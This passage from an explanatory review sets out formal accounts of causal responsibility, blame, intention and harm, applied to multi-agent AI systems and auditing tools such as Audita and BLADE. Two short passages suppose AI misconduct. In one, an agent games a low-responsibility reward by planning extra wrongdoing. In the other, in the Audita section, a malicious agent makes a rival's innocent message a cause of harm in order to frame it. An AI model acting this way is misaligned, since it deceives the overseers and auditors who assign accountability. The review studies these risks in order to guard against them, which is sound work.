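The number changes with the version of the causal definition. In the 2015 version, the other variables may only keep their actual values, so there are no changes to count. Du and Chen (2026), in *Audita*, a system for auditing accidents among robots and software agents, use 1 / (|*X*| + |*W*|) instead, where |*X*| is the number of events in the cause and |*W*| the number of variables held fixed. For the elections, the two formulas agree: in the 11–0 case, a cause consists of six votes, which again gives 1/6. They disagree about Suzy, whose rock shattered the bottle before Billy's could:

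| Definition and model | Suzy's throw | Billy's throw |
|---|---|---|
| 2001, variables for the throws only | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 2001, with variables for whose rock hit | 1 | 0 |
| 2001, with those variables, and Billy cannot miss | 1/2 | 0 |
| 2015, variables for the throws only | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 2015, with variables for whose rock hit | 1/2 | 0 |

In the second row, Suzy gets 1 because we only need to hold fixed the fact that Billy's rock did not hit, and holding a fact fixed changes nothing. If we rule out the strange scenario in which Billy misses, we have to suppose that he did not throw, which is one change and gives 1/2. In the last row, the fixed variable counts towards the total, which again gives 1/2. Whether Suzy is fully or half responsible therefore depends on whether we count facts held fixed, and it is hard to see what fact about Suzy or the bottle could settle that.

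Computing the degree is at least as hard as deciding whether an event is a cause, because a degree above 0 means the event is a cause. When all variables are true-or-false, a program can find *k* by repeatedly halving the range of candidates. For a model with a thousand variables, it needs to check only about ten times whether a given number of changes is enough, though each check can be very hard.

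### Blame as expected responsibility

The degree of responsibility takes the facts as known, but the agent may not have known them. Chockler and Halpern therefore define the *degree of blame* as the expected degree of responsibility, given what the agent believed before acting. We list the situations the agent considered possible, each consisting of a causal model and a context, and calculate

degree of blame = Σ (probability of the situation) × (degree of responsibility in that situation).

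Suppose ten excellent marksmen fire at a prisoner, who dies. One rifle held a live bullet, the other nine held blanks, and no marksman knew which he had. The man with the live bullet has a degree of responsibility of 1, and the others have 0. Each man's degree of blame is 1/10, because he gave his own rifle a one-in-ten chance of holding the live bullet (1/10 × 1 + 9/10 × 0 = 1/10).

Responsibility and blame can take opposite values. If the man with the live bullet had been certain that he had a blank, his responsibility would be 1 and his blame 0. A man who fired a blank but was certain that he had the live bullet would have a responsibility of 0 and a blame of 1.

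The formula can use the beliefs the agent actually had or the beliefs the agent should have had. In the invented hospital, say a doctor signs the program's order to put Mrs Adler on the high dose, and we want his degree of blame for her failure to recover:

- If he was sure that the program never misreads a chart, he was sure that she was robust. Robust patients always recover on the high dose, so his degree of blame is 0.
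- If he knew that it misreads one chart in five, he should have expected that 60 of every 500 patients on the high dose would fail to recover because of it. His degree of blame is 0.12.
- If he should have examined her, he should have known that she was frail. Of the frail patients, 60% have a mild infection and would recover on the standard dose, so his degree of blame is 0.6.

A third possibility is to use the agent's beliefs after the bad outcome, which is itself evidence. Chockler and Halpern note that different legal theories have relied on each of the three. Mrs Adler's lawyer and the hospital's lawyer could agree on the causal model and the formula but still disagree about which beliefs to put into it.

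### Do people's judgments follow the number?

Lagnado and colleagues tested the degree of responsibility against ordinary people's judgments. They used team games, in which the causal structure is clear and all players want the same thing, so differences in intention do not affect the judgments.

In one experiment, teams of four had to estimate the number of triangles in a complicated figure. Depending on the condition, the team won if at least one player was exactly right, if every player was off by no more than two, or if the errors added up to six or less. Participants then rated each player's responsibility for the result from 0 to 10. As the formula predicts, players got less credit or blame when more changes were needed to make them decisive. But people also blamed a player who was off by four more than one who was off by three, although both had missed the threshold. The formula could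 accommodate this if we counted points of error instead of players as the unit of change, but it doesn't specify which unit to use, and the responsibility it assigns depends on that choice.

A simpler explanation for the main result could be that people divide a fixed amount of responsibility equally among everyone who failed. A second experiment tested this explanation against the formula. A team won if players C and D both succeeded and at least one of A and B did too. Consider two losses in which three of the four players failed. If C was the one who succeeded, only D's result has to change before A's failure becomes decisive, so A's degree of responsibility is 1/2. If B was the one who succeeded, three results have to change (C and D must succeed and B must fail), so A's degree is 1/4. Equal division would give A the same share in both cases. Participants blamed A more when C had succeeded,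 which supports the formula.

It did less well in the third experiment. Forty people recruited online judged contestants in a game show, where each player had to click on a moving dot often enough within a time limit. Some teams needed every member to succeed, some needed only one, and others combined the two requirements. Participants rated how critical player A was to the team before anybody had played, and then rated how responsible A was for various results.

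When all four members of a team failed, participants held one member, A, more responsible if the team had needed four successes than if it had needed only one. The formula gives the opposite ranking. If one success was enough, A alone could have saved the team, so A's degree of responsibility is 1. If four were needed, three others would also have had to change, so A's degree is 1/4. The same problem arises with bystanders who watch an attack that any one of them could have stopped. Each gets a degree of 1 however many there are, although people are known to feel less responsible in a crowd.

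Lagnado and colleagues concluded that people also consider how important somebody's contribution looked beforehand. They call this *criticality*, and call closeness to making a difference, as measured by 1/(*k* + 1), *pivotality*. Their revised model is a weighted sum:

responsibility = *a* + *w* × criticality + (1 − *w*) × pivotality

The constant *a* and the weight *w* come from fitting the model to the data. A player whose success the team needs has a criticality of 1. Players who can substitute for one another divide that value equally, so each of four such players has a criticality of 1/4. The responsibility ratings correlated at 0.77 with pivotality alone, 0.67 with criticality alone, and 0.90 with the weighted sum.

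There is good evidence that people consider both factors. When the researchers kept criticality constant, average ratings on a 100-point scale were 48 for a pivotality of 1/3, 58 for 1/2, and 82 and 90 in two cases where it was 1. When they kept pivotality constant, ratings rose with criticality. The exact formula 1/(*k* + 1) has less support. A cruder model, in which pivotality is 1 for a decisive player and 0 for everyone else, reached 0.89 once the researchers added criticality. The main argument against the cruder model is that people gave substantial responsibility to players who were not decisive, but a formula that fell more slowly than 1/(*k* + 1) might fit that pattern just as well.

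In Vincent's terms, pivotality corresponds to causal responsibility and criticality to part of role responsibility. So when people rated how "responsible" a player was, their answers reflected more than causation, even in a dot-clicking game with no real moral content.

### Agents that react to one another

Robots and software agents usually act in sequence and respond to what they observe, unlike voters and marksmen, who act at the same moment. In *Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic (2022) study a standard model of this situation. At each step, every agent sees part of the world's state and picks an action. The combined actions and chance then determine the next state. The researchers rewrite this process as a structural causal model, with a variable for each action and another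 for the information the agent acted on.

The researchers argue that the 2015 definition gives the wrong answer when one agent reacts to another. Suppose a bodyguard can put an antidote in his employer's water or in his wine. An assassin watches him and poisons whichever drink has no antidote. The bodyguard picks the water, the assassin poisons the wine, and the employer dies. If we hold the poison in the wine fixed, putting the antidote in the wine would have saved the employer, so the 2015 definition counts the bodyguard's choice as a cause of the death. But the bodyguard had no control over the outcome, since the assassin would have poisoned the water if the antidote had been in the wine. Under the researchers' definition, the cause and the facts held fixed with it must together include nothing unnecessary. Changing the assassin's action is enough to save the employer, so only that action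 counts as a cause.

Triantafyllou and colleagues also found a loophole in the degree of responsibility. Consider an assassin who poisons a glass of water and has a second opportunity later. If he would not have used it, his first action was decisive and his degree is 1. If he would have tried again, we also have to suppose that he refrained the second time, so his degree falls to 1/2, even though he was more determined. Triantafyllou and colleagues close the loophole by not counting an agent's own further actions in the denominator, which gives both assassins a degree of 1. Without a correction like this, an agent rewarded for a low degree of responsibility could improve its score by planning extra wrongdoing that it never had to carry out.

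In simulations of the card game Goofspiel, removing the causes that the researchers consider spurious changed the agents' degrees of responsibility substantially. The largest total change ranged from 50% to 112%, depending on the attribution method. These figures assume a particular mechanism, because the researchers had to choose one family of causal models among several that fit the process equally well.

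Other researchers define responsibility in a formal logic, so that a program can check statements about it. *Computational Grounding of Responsibility Attribution and Anticipation in LTLf* (De Giacomo, Lorini and colleagues, 2024) gives yes-or-no definitions. An agent is *actively* responsible if its choice forces the outcome whatever anybody else does, and *passively* responsible if it let the outcome happen when it could have prevented it. A robot that leaves a plant unwatered on a day without rain is passively responsible for the plant's death. Its responsibility is *inexcusable* if another strategy would have prevented the outcome and would have done at least as well at preventing it in all other circumstances, because then not knowing whether it would rain is no excuse. A robot can also apply the definitions before it acts, to check which choices might make it responsible.

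Mu and Najib (2026), in *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems*, add chance and degrees. In their example, two self-driving vehicles approach a junction in the snow and neither brakes, so they collide. The first vehicle's brakes would have failed with probability 0.2 and the second's with probability 0.6. One vehicle stopping is enough to avoid the collision:

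| Who brakes | Chance of a collision |
|---|---|
| Both | 0.12 |
| Only the first | 0.20 |
| Only the second | 0.60 |
| Neither | 1.00 |

Mu and Najib divide responsibility using the *Shapley value*, a method from game theory that averages the difference a participant makes over every order in which the participants could join. The first vehicle's decision not to brake raises the chance of a collision from 0.12 to 0.60 if the second vehicle brakes, and from 0.20 to 1 if it does not. The average increase, 0.64, is the first vehicle's share of responsibility. The same calculation gives the second vehicle 0.24. The two shares add up to 0.88, which is all the risk the vehicles could have avoided.

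Unlike Chockler and Halpern's degrees, these numbers are shares of a whole, which makes them more useful to an insurer. If both vehicles had perfect brakes, either could have prevented the collision alone, so Chockler and Halpern's formula would give each of them 1, while the Shapley value would give each 1/2. However, the vehicle with the worse brakes gets the smaller share because it had less power to prevent the collision, and the calculation leaves out whoever put it on a snowy road in that condition.

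The logic, PATL-SR, has an operator for statements such as "the first vehicle's degree of responsibility for a crash within two steps is at most 0.3". A program can check any such statement using memory that grows polynomially with the size of the problem, although the time it needs may grow much faster. Mu and Najib also show how to compute stable combinations of strategies for agents that weigh their rewards against the responsibility they would incur.

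### Re-running the failure or asking a model

All these methods need a causal model, and nobody hands an investigator the equations of a group of language models that have just ruined a job. But software can be run again. Du and Chen's system, Audita, makes use of this:

1. Every agent signs its messages and cites the earlier messages it is acting on, and the system seals them in a record that nobody can alter unnoticed.
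2. After an accident, Audita discards commands whose effects never reached the outcome.
3. It grades the remaining ones with 1 / (|*X*| + |*W*|). Omissions can be causes too, such as a halt that a supervisor should have ordered.
4. It re-runs the events with the supposed cause changed and the fixed variables held at their actual values. It reports the cause only if the risk of the accident falls by a margin set in advance.
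5. It checks whether each agent broke a duty that somebody had registered beforehand.

The last step is there because a causal degree is easy to manipulate. A malicious agent could follow a rule to issue the harmful command only if its rival's message is present. The rival's innocent message then really is a but-for cause of the harm, with a degree of 1, and an untampered re-run confirms it. Audita therefore finds an agent culpable only if it both contributed to the outcome and broke a duty.

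Du and Chen tested the system in two settings. The first was a team of language-model agents solving school mathematics problems, with a planner, three solvers, an aggregator that combines the answers and a verifier. The second was CulpaBench, their own benchmark of more than 1,000 simulated incidents. They based the structures of these incidents on 42 public records of robot accidents. The table shows the distance between the reported degrees of responsibility and the true ones, so 0 is perfect.

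| Method | Mathematics team | CulpaBench average |
|---|---|---|
| Language model reads the whole log and names a culprit | 0.589 | 0.303 |
| Change one step at a time | 0.408 | 0.433 |
| Shapley value | 0.223 | 0.452 |
| Audita without duties | 0.408 | 0.367 |
| Audita, with access to the correct answers | 0.170 | 0.000 |
| Audita, without access to them | 0.159 | – |

The perfect score shows that Audita correctly computes its own definition, not that the definition is right, because the "true" degrees come from the same kind of calculation. The comparison also disadvantages a judge that names a single culprit, since at least 95% of the failures in the mathematics team had two, a solver that made a mistake and an aggregator that should have caught it. Audita's advantage on the mathematics team came from the duties, because without them it did no better than the method that changes one step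 at a time. When Du and Chen changed only the standard of duty and kept the causal facts the same, the finding of culpability flipped in 69.8% of cases.

The most telling test used 300 incidents that were nobody's fault. Audita assigned no blame in any of them, while the language-model judges named a culprit every time, even though their instructions allowed the answer "none". The judges were Qwen2.5 and Llama-3.1 models, which are much weaker than current ones, so newer models may make this error less often. Even so, an investigator who uses such a judge should first check that it can answer "none" when nobody is at fault.

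Asking a model has a great practical advantage because it works on an ordinary log. Audita's re-runs, by contrast, are exact only if the investigator has the same model weights and random seeds and runs the agents one at a time. If another company hosts the model, the investigator can only repeat the run many times and compare frequencies.

In *BLADE*, Guo, Long and Zhang (2026) try to make the judge's analysis more careful without re-running anything. A model first estimates which earlier steps each step relied on. It then examines the most important handoffs and classifies how the receiving agent used the information. In one failed run, a program correctly identified Braintree and Honolulu as the two US presidential birthplaces farthest apart, but the next agent misread this as Honolulu and Quincy. That agent introduced the error, and later agents only passed it on. Finally, the model uses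 the whole log and these findings to identify the decisive step.

Averaged over five collections totalling 1,228 failed runs, BLADE found the step that the benchmark marked as decisive 57.6% of the time. The same model found it 52.0% of the time when it only read the log. Analysing all the runs cost about two dollars. BLADE's accuracy ranged from 81% on a collection of planted errors to 31% on one of naturally occurring failures.

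Nobody has compared BLADE and Audita on the same test, and they address different questions. The benchmarks that Guo and colleagues used apply a but-for test, defining the decisive error as the earliest one whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. If two agents make separate mistakes and either mistake alone would have ruined the job, no step meets that definition, but Audita would give each agent a responsibility score of 1/2.

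## What has to be added to causation to get blame?

Du and Chen's auditing system checks for broken duties because an agent can contribute to an accident without deserving blame for it. Duty is only one of the things that people add to causation to blame somebody. Attribution theorists have worked on the full list since the 1950s, and Yu and colleagues, who test language models for the same parts, compare three of their theories. Bernard Weiner's theory (1995) ends in a judgment of responsibility, and Kelly Shaver's (1985) ends in a judgment of blame. *A Theory of Blame* (Malle, Guglielmo and Monroe, 2014) presents the third, the *path model*, as an account of what people consider and when.

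| Step | Weiner | Shaver | Path model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Did the outcome come from the person or the situation? | Did a person cause it? | Did somebody cause an event that violated a norm? |
| 2 | Could the person have acted otherwise? | Did the person foresee it? | Was it intentional? |
| 3 | Were there mitigating circumstances? | Did the person intend it? | If intentional: did the reasons justify it? If not: did the person have a duty to prevent it? |
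| 4 | – | Did the person act freely? | If unintentional: could the person have prevented it? |
| 5 | – | Is there a justification or an excuse? | – |

Suppose a doctor signs the order that puts Mrs Adler on the high dose. If he meant to damage her kidneys, the only remaining question in the path model is why he did it. If he didn't mean to, people ask whether he had a duty to protect her from a wrong dose, and then whether he could have foreseen and prevented the mistake. They usually consider duty first because it takes less information to judge. Everyone knows that doctors should prevent wrong doses, but people would have to find out whether this doctor had time to examine her. A program that follows the path model therefore needs separate branches for intentional and unintentional damage. A fixed weighted average of all the parts would count the doctor's capacity to prevent the damage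 even if he caused it on purpose.

Malle and his co-authors leave the word "responsibility" out of their model because researchers have used it for causation, duty, foreknowledge, intention and blame itself. One team told participants that moral responsibility meant being worthy of blame, and another told participants that blame meant being morally responsible.

The main evidence for this order comes from experiments in which people read about a bad event and could ask for more information. People mostly asked about causes first, then about intention once they knew that somebody had caused the event, and then about reasons once they knew that it was intentional. The same pattern appeared when researchers offered them pieces of information instead, even when they had only two seconds to accept or refuse. In another experiment, participants read that Eric broke Monica's arm, which most people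 take to be an accident. They were slower to revise their blame when they learned Eric's reason than when they learned whether he could have prevented it. The model predicts this delay if learning a reason forces people to go back and switch from the branch for unintentional acts to the one for intentional acts. The evidence for duty is weaker, since most studies use stories in which the agent obviously had a duty.

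Some psychologists think that people can blame first and infer the mental states afterwards. Malle, Guglielmo and Monroe (2012), in *Moral, Cognitive, and Social*, call these theories "blame-early" models. Spellman, in *Blame, Cause, and Counterfactuals*, replies to the path model that blame may be part of a process that runs in both directions and repeats. If annotators who already blame the doctor are readier to say that he foresaw the damage, their scores for foreknowledge are partly scores for blame, and a program that computes blame from them is circular. This problem may be limited because people expect accusers to give grounds. *Cognitive Blame Is Socially Shaped* argues that communities set standards of evidence for blame because unfounded accusations do harm.

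### Blameworthiness as a change in probability

None of these theories says how to compute a number. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner do this for part of the problem. They divide moral responsibility into causation, blameworthiness and intention, and define the last two. Their *degree of blameworthiness* starts from how much the action *a* raised the chance of the outcome compared with an alternative *a*′:

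δ = max(0, P(outcome if *a*) − P(outcome if *a*′))

They then reduce this difference if the alternative would have cost the agent more:

degree of blameworthiness relative to *a*′ = δ × (*N* − max(*c*(*a*′) − *c*(*a*), 0)) / *N*

Here *c* is the expected cost of an action to the agent, and *N* is a number larger than the cost of any available action. The overall degree is the highest value across the alternatives.

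In their lever case, six people will die if the agent does nothing. If he pulls a lever, five of them will still die, but the sixth will die with a probability of only 0.2. If he does nothing, δ is 1 − 1 = 0 for each of the five deaths, so he is not blameworthy for them. For the sixth death, δ is 1 − 0.2 = 0.8, which is his degree of blameworthiness if pulling the lever requires no sacrifice from him. He is therefore blameworthy only for what the better action would have made less likely.

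The cost factor handles cases like that of Bob, who could have saved Tom only by giving up his own life, and did nothing. His inaction raised the chance of Tom's death from 0 to 1, so δ has its maximum value, yet hardly anyone would blame him. If dying costs Bob 100 units, his degree of blameworthiness is 1/101, or about 0.01, when *N* = 101, and 0.9 when *N* = 1,000. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner say that *N* reflects how important we judge cost to be and that the choice is somewhat subjective. So we have to judge for ourselves that Bob need not die for Tom, and then choose an *N* that reflects that judgment.

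Blameworthiness can differ from Chockler and Halpern's degree of blame, which is the expected degree of responsibility. The doctor who knows that the program misreads one chart in five and signs its order anyway has a degree of blame of 0.12 for Mrs Adler's failure to recover. But of every 500 patients whom the program puts on the high dose, 100 fail to recover, and 120 would fail to on the standard dose. Signing the order lowered the chance of failure from 0.24 to 0.20, so δ and his blameworthiness are both 0. If he should have known that she was frail, both measures are 0.6. The degree of blame counts the patients whom the dose could be expected to hurt, while blameworthiness weighs them against those it could be expected to help. Blameworthiness seems closer to how we judge a doctor who made a reasonable bet, provided that he had no duty to examine her.

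Blameworthiness works less well for groups. If every fisherman in a large fleet justifiably believes that the others will overfish, no one fisherman makes much difference to whether the stocks collapse. Each may then have a degree of blameworthiness well below an equal share, so the degrees add up to far less than full blame. The fleet, treated as a single agent, has a degree close to 1 because the fishermen could have prevented the collapse together. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner suggest that Chockler and Halpern's measures could help divide this collective blame among the members, but leave the method for further research.

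### What did the agent intend?

In the *trolley problem*, a runaway trolley is about to kill five people on the main track. An agent can pull a lever that diverts it to a side track, where it will kill one man. Pulling the lever raises the chance of that man's death from 0 to 1, so under the formula the agent is fully blameworthy for the death. Most people still think the agent may pull the lever. They are less willing to allow it in a variant called *loop*, where the side track rejoins the main one before it reaches the five, and the trolley stops only because it hits the man. The deaths and the agent's degree of blameworthiness are the same in both versions. The obvious difference is that in the loop the agent uses the man to stop the trolley.

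Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner try to capture this difference with a definition of intention. Roughly, somebody intends an outcome if he would not have bothered to act had the outcome been certain anyway. The test has three steps:

1. Fix one or more outcomes at the values that the action would give them.
2. Check whether some alternative action is now at least as good for the agent, by his own expected utility.
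3. If so, and if no smaller set of outcomes would have had the same effect, he acted in order to affect the outcomes in the set.

To apply the test to the trolley problem, suppose each death lowers the agent's utility by 1 and pulling the lever lowers it by 0.1. Pulling the lever then has a utility of −1.1 in every version.

| Version | What we fix | Utility of not pulling | Intended? |
|---|---|---|---|
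| No loop | The five survive | 0 | yes |
| No loop | The man dies | −6 | no |
| Loop, with separate variables for the hit and the death | The trolley hits the man | −1 | yes |
| Loop, with separate variables for the hit and the death | The man dies | −6 | no |
| Loop, with one variable for both | The man dies | −1 | yes |

In the trolley problem without the loop, the agent intends to save the five and doesn't intend the man's death. With the loop, he intends to hit the man. Whether he also intends to kill him depends on whether the model has separate variables for the hit and the death. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner consider a single variable appropriate if the agent cannot imagine hitting the man without killing him. That rule is sensible, but to apply it we have to know how the agent pictured the situation, and a defence lawyer would prefer separate variables because they allow the agent to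 intend the hit without intending the death.

The definition allows several outcomes in step 1 to handle cases like that of Louis, who plants a bomb to kill both Rufus and Sibella and would have done it for either death alone. If we fix only one death, the other still gives him a reason to plant the bomb, so we would wrongly conclude that he intended neither. Under the last condition, the intended outcome is the best one the agent thought possible. A surgeon who operates on a dangerous tumour and loses the patient did act to affect whether the patient lived, but the outcome he intended was a cure.

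Intention also depends on which alternatives we compare a choice with. A man takes a job that pays $1,000 and impresses his girlfriend. If we compare his choice with having no job, he intends both to earn the money and to impress her. But if everybody expected him to take another job with the same pay, and we compare his choice only with that job, he intends only to impress her.

All of this assumes that the agent maximizes expected utility, meaning that he picks the action with the best average result according to his own probabilities and preferences. The assumption is important because we use it to work out what he would have done had things been different. The way people judge others provides some evidence for it. In experiments that Kleiman-Weiner and others published in 2015, more people approved of pulling the lever when it saved more lives, or when the one person it saved was the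 agent's brother.

But the assumption is demanding. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner concede that people don't have complete probabilities and utilities, that constructing them takes effort, and that people won't agree on what a "reasonable" person's should be. They also doubt that maximizing expected utility is always the right rule, and suggest trying sets of probabilities, or rules that guard against the worst case. Their definition of intention has trouble with weakness of will. It counts an action as intentional only if no alternative had a higher expected utility, so a man who lights a cigarette while believing he would be better off without it does not light it intentionally. We could avoid this by adjusting his utilities until smoking comes out best, but then the assumption would fit any behaviour. The definition also works poorly for unlikely outcomes, since it implies that someone who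 buys a lottery ticket "intends" to win the jackpot. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner say "hopes" would be a better word there.

Duty enters their account only indirectly, for example when the modeller adds the morally right action to the list of alternatives. Ramírez Abarca (2023), in *A Logic-Based Analysis of Responsibility*, treats it as a separate part. His logic has operators for what an agent brought about, knew, intended and ought to have done. An agent *objectively* ought to do what the best available actions have in common, given the facts. He *subjectively* ought to do what is best in every situation that he can't rule out. If Mrs Adler's doctor is wrongly certain that she is robust, he objectively ought to give her the standard dose and subjectively ought to give her the high one. A single verdict on whether he "did his duty" would hide that difference. But the logic compares actions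 without using probabilities. If he thinks there is any chance that the program misread her chart, neither dose is best in every situation he can't rule out, so he has no subjective duty to choose either.

### Combining causation with belief

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner keep causation, blameworthiness and intention separate because they don't know how people combine them. *Moral Responsibility for AI Systems* (Beckers, 2023) combines causation with the agent's beliefs, building on Braham and van Hees (2012). For an agent to be responsible, it must have had control over the action, the action must have caused the outcome, and the agent must have believed that some alternative would have avoided responsibility. Beckers assumes that an AI system has control whenever its program is running correctly. The belief condition is circular unless it specifies exactly what the agent had to believe, and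 the accounts differ on this. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner never fully define responsibility, so the second row is Beckers's reconstruction.

| Account | Causal condition | Epistemic condition |
|---|---|---|
| Braham and van Hees | The action directly caused the outcome under the NESS test | The agent thought an alternative was less likely to *cause* the outcome |
| Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner | The action was a cause, or part of one, under the 2015 Halpern-Pearl definition | The agent thought the outcome was less likely under an alternative |
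| Beckers | The action was a cause under the counterfactual NESS definition | The agent thought the outcome was less likely under an alternative, or equally likely but less likely to be the agent's doing |

Beckers first objects that Braham and van Hees describe cases as games in which the players' strategies fix the outcome in one step. Such a game can't show whose rock hit, and neither can the model of Suzy and Billy that has variables only for the throws. Adding the intermediate steps and chaining the direct causes together brings back the other problem with NESS, that Suzy's *not* throwing can count as a cause of the bottle breaking. Beckers uses an example with two assassins to show what this would mean for responsibility. Only the second assassin fires, and the victim dies. The first has a real gun but believes it is a flare gun, which he could fire to warn the victim to duck, and he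 doesn't fire it. He would be responsible for the death because he did not fire a real gun at the victim. The counterfactual NESS definition avoids both problems.

Beckers criticizes the Halpern-Pearl definition using a case in which A loads B's gun, B decides not to shoot, and C shoots the prisoner because B didn't. The case has the same structure as the lamp with the emergency generator, so loading the gun is part of a cause of the death. If A expected B to shoot, A is responsible for the death even though nobody fired the gun A loaded. Guilty people can also fail to count as causes under the definition. Suppose a gang leader orders his men to join him in shooting somebody, they all obey, and any one of the bullets would have been enough to kill. Under the 2015 definition, only the leader is a cause of the death.

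The accounts also disagree about whether the agent should have kept the probability of the outcome low or the probability of causing it. In one of Beckers's cases, two assassins each control a switch connected to a bomb with three detonators. One detonator works whenever the first switch is on, one works if *only* the first is on, and one works if *only* the second is on. The second assassin thinks there is a 60% chance that the first will turn on his switch. He turns on his own, which raises the chance of an explosion from 60% to 100% but lowers the chance that he *causes* it from 60% to 40%. If the first switch is on, the bomb explodes whatever he does, but leaving his own switch off would count as a cause because it would set off an extra detonator. Turning his switch on causes the explosion only if the first switch is off. Under Braham and van Hees's condition, he is not responsible for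 the explosion, even though he made it certain, because he chose the action less likely to cause it. Beckers concludes that minimizing the chance of the outcome must take priority.

Beckers thinks responsibility depends on more than the chance of the outcome. Suppose each member of a ten-man firing squad is certain that the other nine will shoot. Nobody's shot raises the chance of death, so under Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's condition nobody is responsible. Beckers finds this unacceptable, so his own condition has a second clause saying that when the outcome is equally likely either way, an agent should avoid causing it.

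Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner would probably accept the result that Beckers rejects. They describe a man who votes for a candidate whom the army would certainly install anyway, and they consider a blameworthiness of 0 reasonable for him. They add that such certainty is unrealistic, and that his blameworthiness rises as the army's success becomes less certain. Beckers's answer seems right for the firing squad and theirs for the election, although neither the marksman nor the voter could change the outcome. People may be judging the act of shooting at a person as well as its outcome, and neither account includes a judgment of the act itself.

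Beckers also defines a degree of responsibility as the amount by which the action raised the chance of the outcome, plus a weight α times the amount by which it raised the chance of the agent causing that outcome. Both increases are measured against the action the agent should have taken to avoid responsibility. Suppose a reliable assassin and a hesitant one both shoot, and either bullet would have killed. If the reliable one expected his partner to shoot with probability 0.1, his degree is 0.9 + α. If the hesitant one expected his partner to shoot with probability 0.9, his degree is 0.1 + α. This agrees with a 2021 study by Kirfel and Lagnado, in which people held an agent who acted typically more responsible than one who acted atypically when either action was enough for the outcome. When the outcome needed both actions, the ranking reversed, as the formula also predicts.

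Bob meets both of Beckers's conditions for responsibility for Tom's death, since he could have prevented it and knew that he could. But Beckers regards responsibility as only a precondition for blame, and leaves the burden of the alternative, the harm done and possibly intention for a later definition of blame.

### A program that assigns blame from a conversation

The definitions so far start from a finished causal model and a list of probabilities. Mao and Gratch (2012), in *Modeling Social Causality and Responsibility Judgment in Multi-Agent Interactions*, built a program that works out the mental parts for itself, from what people say and do. They took their variables from Shaver but dropped his strict order, as Weiner does. The program has a library of plans, which lists each action's preconditions and effects, the ways to carry it out, who performs it and who has authority over it.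 It then proceeds as follows:

1. It draws conclusions from the dialogue. If somebody tells you a fact, you know it. An order from a superior shows what the superior intends and creates an obligation to obey. If you propose something else instead, you don't intend what the superior ordered, and both of you now know that there is an alternative. If you then accept the order anyway, your superior coerced you.
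2. It draws conclusions from the plans. If your superior coerced you into an action, the coercion extends to the action's effects. If there were several ways to carry it out, it extends only to the effects that all of them share.
3. It starts with whoever performed the action and moves up the chain of command for as long as it finds coercion.
4. It assigns a high degree of responsibility if the person it arrives at intended the outcome, a low degree if not, and a medium degree if the evidence is unclear. Multiplying this by how bad the outcome was gives the intensity of blame.

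Mao and Gratch ran the program in a military training system where a student plays a lieutenant and software controls his soldiers. The student orders his sergeant to send two squads to help another unit. The sergeant objects that this would split their forces and suggests sending one. The student repeats the order, the sergeant gives in "against my recommendation", and a squad leader named Lopez carries it out. The program starts with Lopez, then shifts the blame for the split to the sergeant who gave him the order, and finally to the lieutenant. It assigns the lieutenant a high degree of responsibility because he knew of an alternative that would have kept the unit together and rejected it.

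That last inference is questionable, because the lieutenant may have wanted to send more help and accepted the split as a result. Under Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition, the split is an unintended side effect if he would have sent two squads even without splitting the unit and would not have sent them merely to split it.

To test the program, Mao and Gratch gave 48 people versions of a well-known story in which a company's new project harms the environment. Participants answered questions about what the characters knew, wanted and intended, and rated how much the characters were to blame on a scale from 1 to 6.

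| Version | Blame for the chairman | Blame for the vice president | Whom the program blames |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody foresaw the harm | 3.00 | 3.73 | Vice president |
| Chairman knew of the harm and ordered the program | 5.63 | 3.77 | Chairman |
| Vice president also proposed a harmless alternative | 5.63 | 3.23 | Chairman |
| Chairman let the vice president choose | 4.13 | 5.20 | Vice president |

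The program always assigned blame to the person whom participants blamed more, although participants also gave the other person a good deal of blame. On the questions about mental states, its average agreement with a participant was 0.73, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Some of the disagreement was about intention. In the second version, the chairman says he only wants to make as much profit as he can. The program inferred that he did not intend to harm the environment, but 10 of the 30 people who answered said that he did.

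In a second study, 27 people judged four versions of the firing squad in which one of ten rifles holds a live bullet. With no commander, 19 of them blamed all ten marksmen. When a commander gave the order, most blamed only him, and more did so if the marksmen had first refused. When the marksmen could choose between bullets and blanks, people were split between blaming only those who chose bullets and blaming the commander as well. The program matched the most common answer in the first three versions and partly matched it in the fourth. Chockler and Halpern's degree of blame matched it only in the first.

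This comparison is less fair to Chockler and Halpern's formula than it looks. In the second and third versions, the formula gives the commander a degree of 1 and each marksman 1/10. Mao and Gratch recorded this as "commander and all marksmen" and marked it wrong, although the commander's degree is ten times each marksman's. They also designed the stories to vary coercion and intention, which their program represents and the formula doesn't. The results are good evidence that people consider coercion, but weaker evidence that the program's rules are right.

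A bigger gap in Mao and Gratch's program is that it doesn't check whether the agent had a duty to prevent an unintended harm and could have done so. According to the path model, people consider both. In the program, "obligation" means a subordinate's duty to obey, and an agent gets a low degree of responsibility for any outcome it clearly did not intend. A doctor who never looked at Mrs Adler's chart would therefore get the same rating as one who carefully read a forged copy.

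## When does an action harm someone?

People usually blame somebody for an outcome only if it was bad for someone, so a program that assigns blame also has to recognize harm. But harm does not require blame. Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022) point out in *Quantifying Harm* that natural events can harm people too.

The most widely accepted definition is the *counterfactual comparative account*, under which an event harms a person if she would have been better off had it not occurred. To put this into a causal model, we need her utility function, *u*. Beckers and colleagues then write the account as three conditions on an event *X* = *x* and an outcome *O* = *o*:

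- **C1.** Both actually happened.
- **C2.** Had *X* been *x*′, the outcome would have been *o*′.
- **C3.** She is worse off in the actual outcome, so *u*(*o*) < *u*(*o*′).

C1 and C2 amount to the but-for test, and C3 adds that the event made things worse.

Bradley considered two problems for this account very serious. One is preemption, which he illustrates with Batman dropping dead of a heart attack a millisecond before a flaming cannonball hits his body. The cannonball would have killed him if he had still been alive, so he would have been no better off without the heart attack, and the account implies that the heart attack did not harm him. Beckers and his co-authors give a military example. A drone bombs a refugee camp misidentified as a rebel base, while the real rebels are about to kill everyone in the camp. The refugees would have died anyway, but hardly anyone would conclude that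 the drone did them no harm.

The other problem is telling harm from a failure to benefit. Batman thinks about giving Robin a set of golf clubs but decides to keep them. Robin would have been better off with the clubs, so under the account, Batman harmed him. It would also follow that we harm everyone we could have given a present to but didn't.

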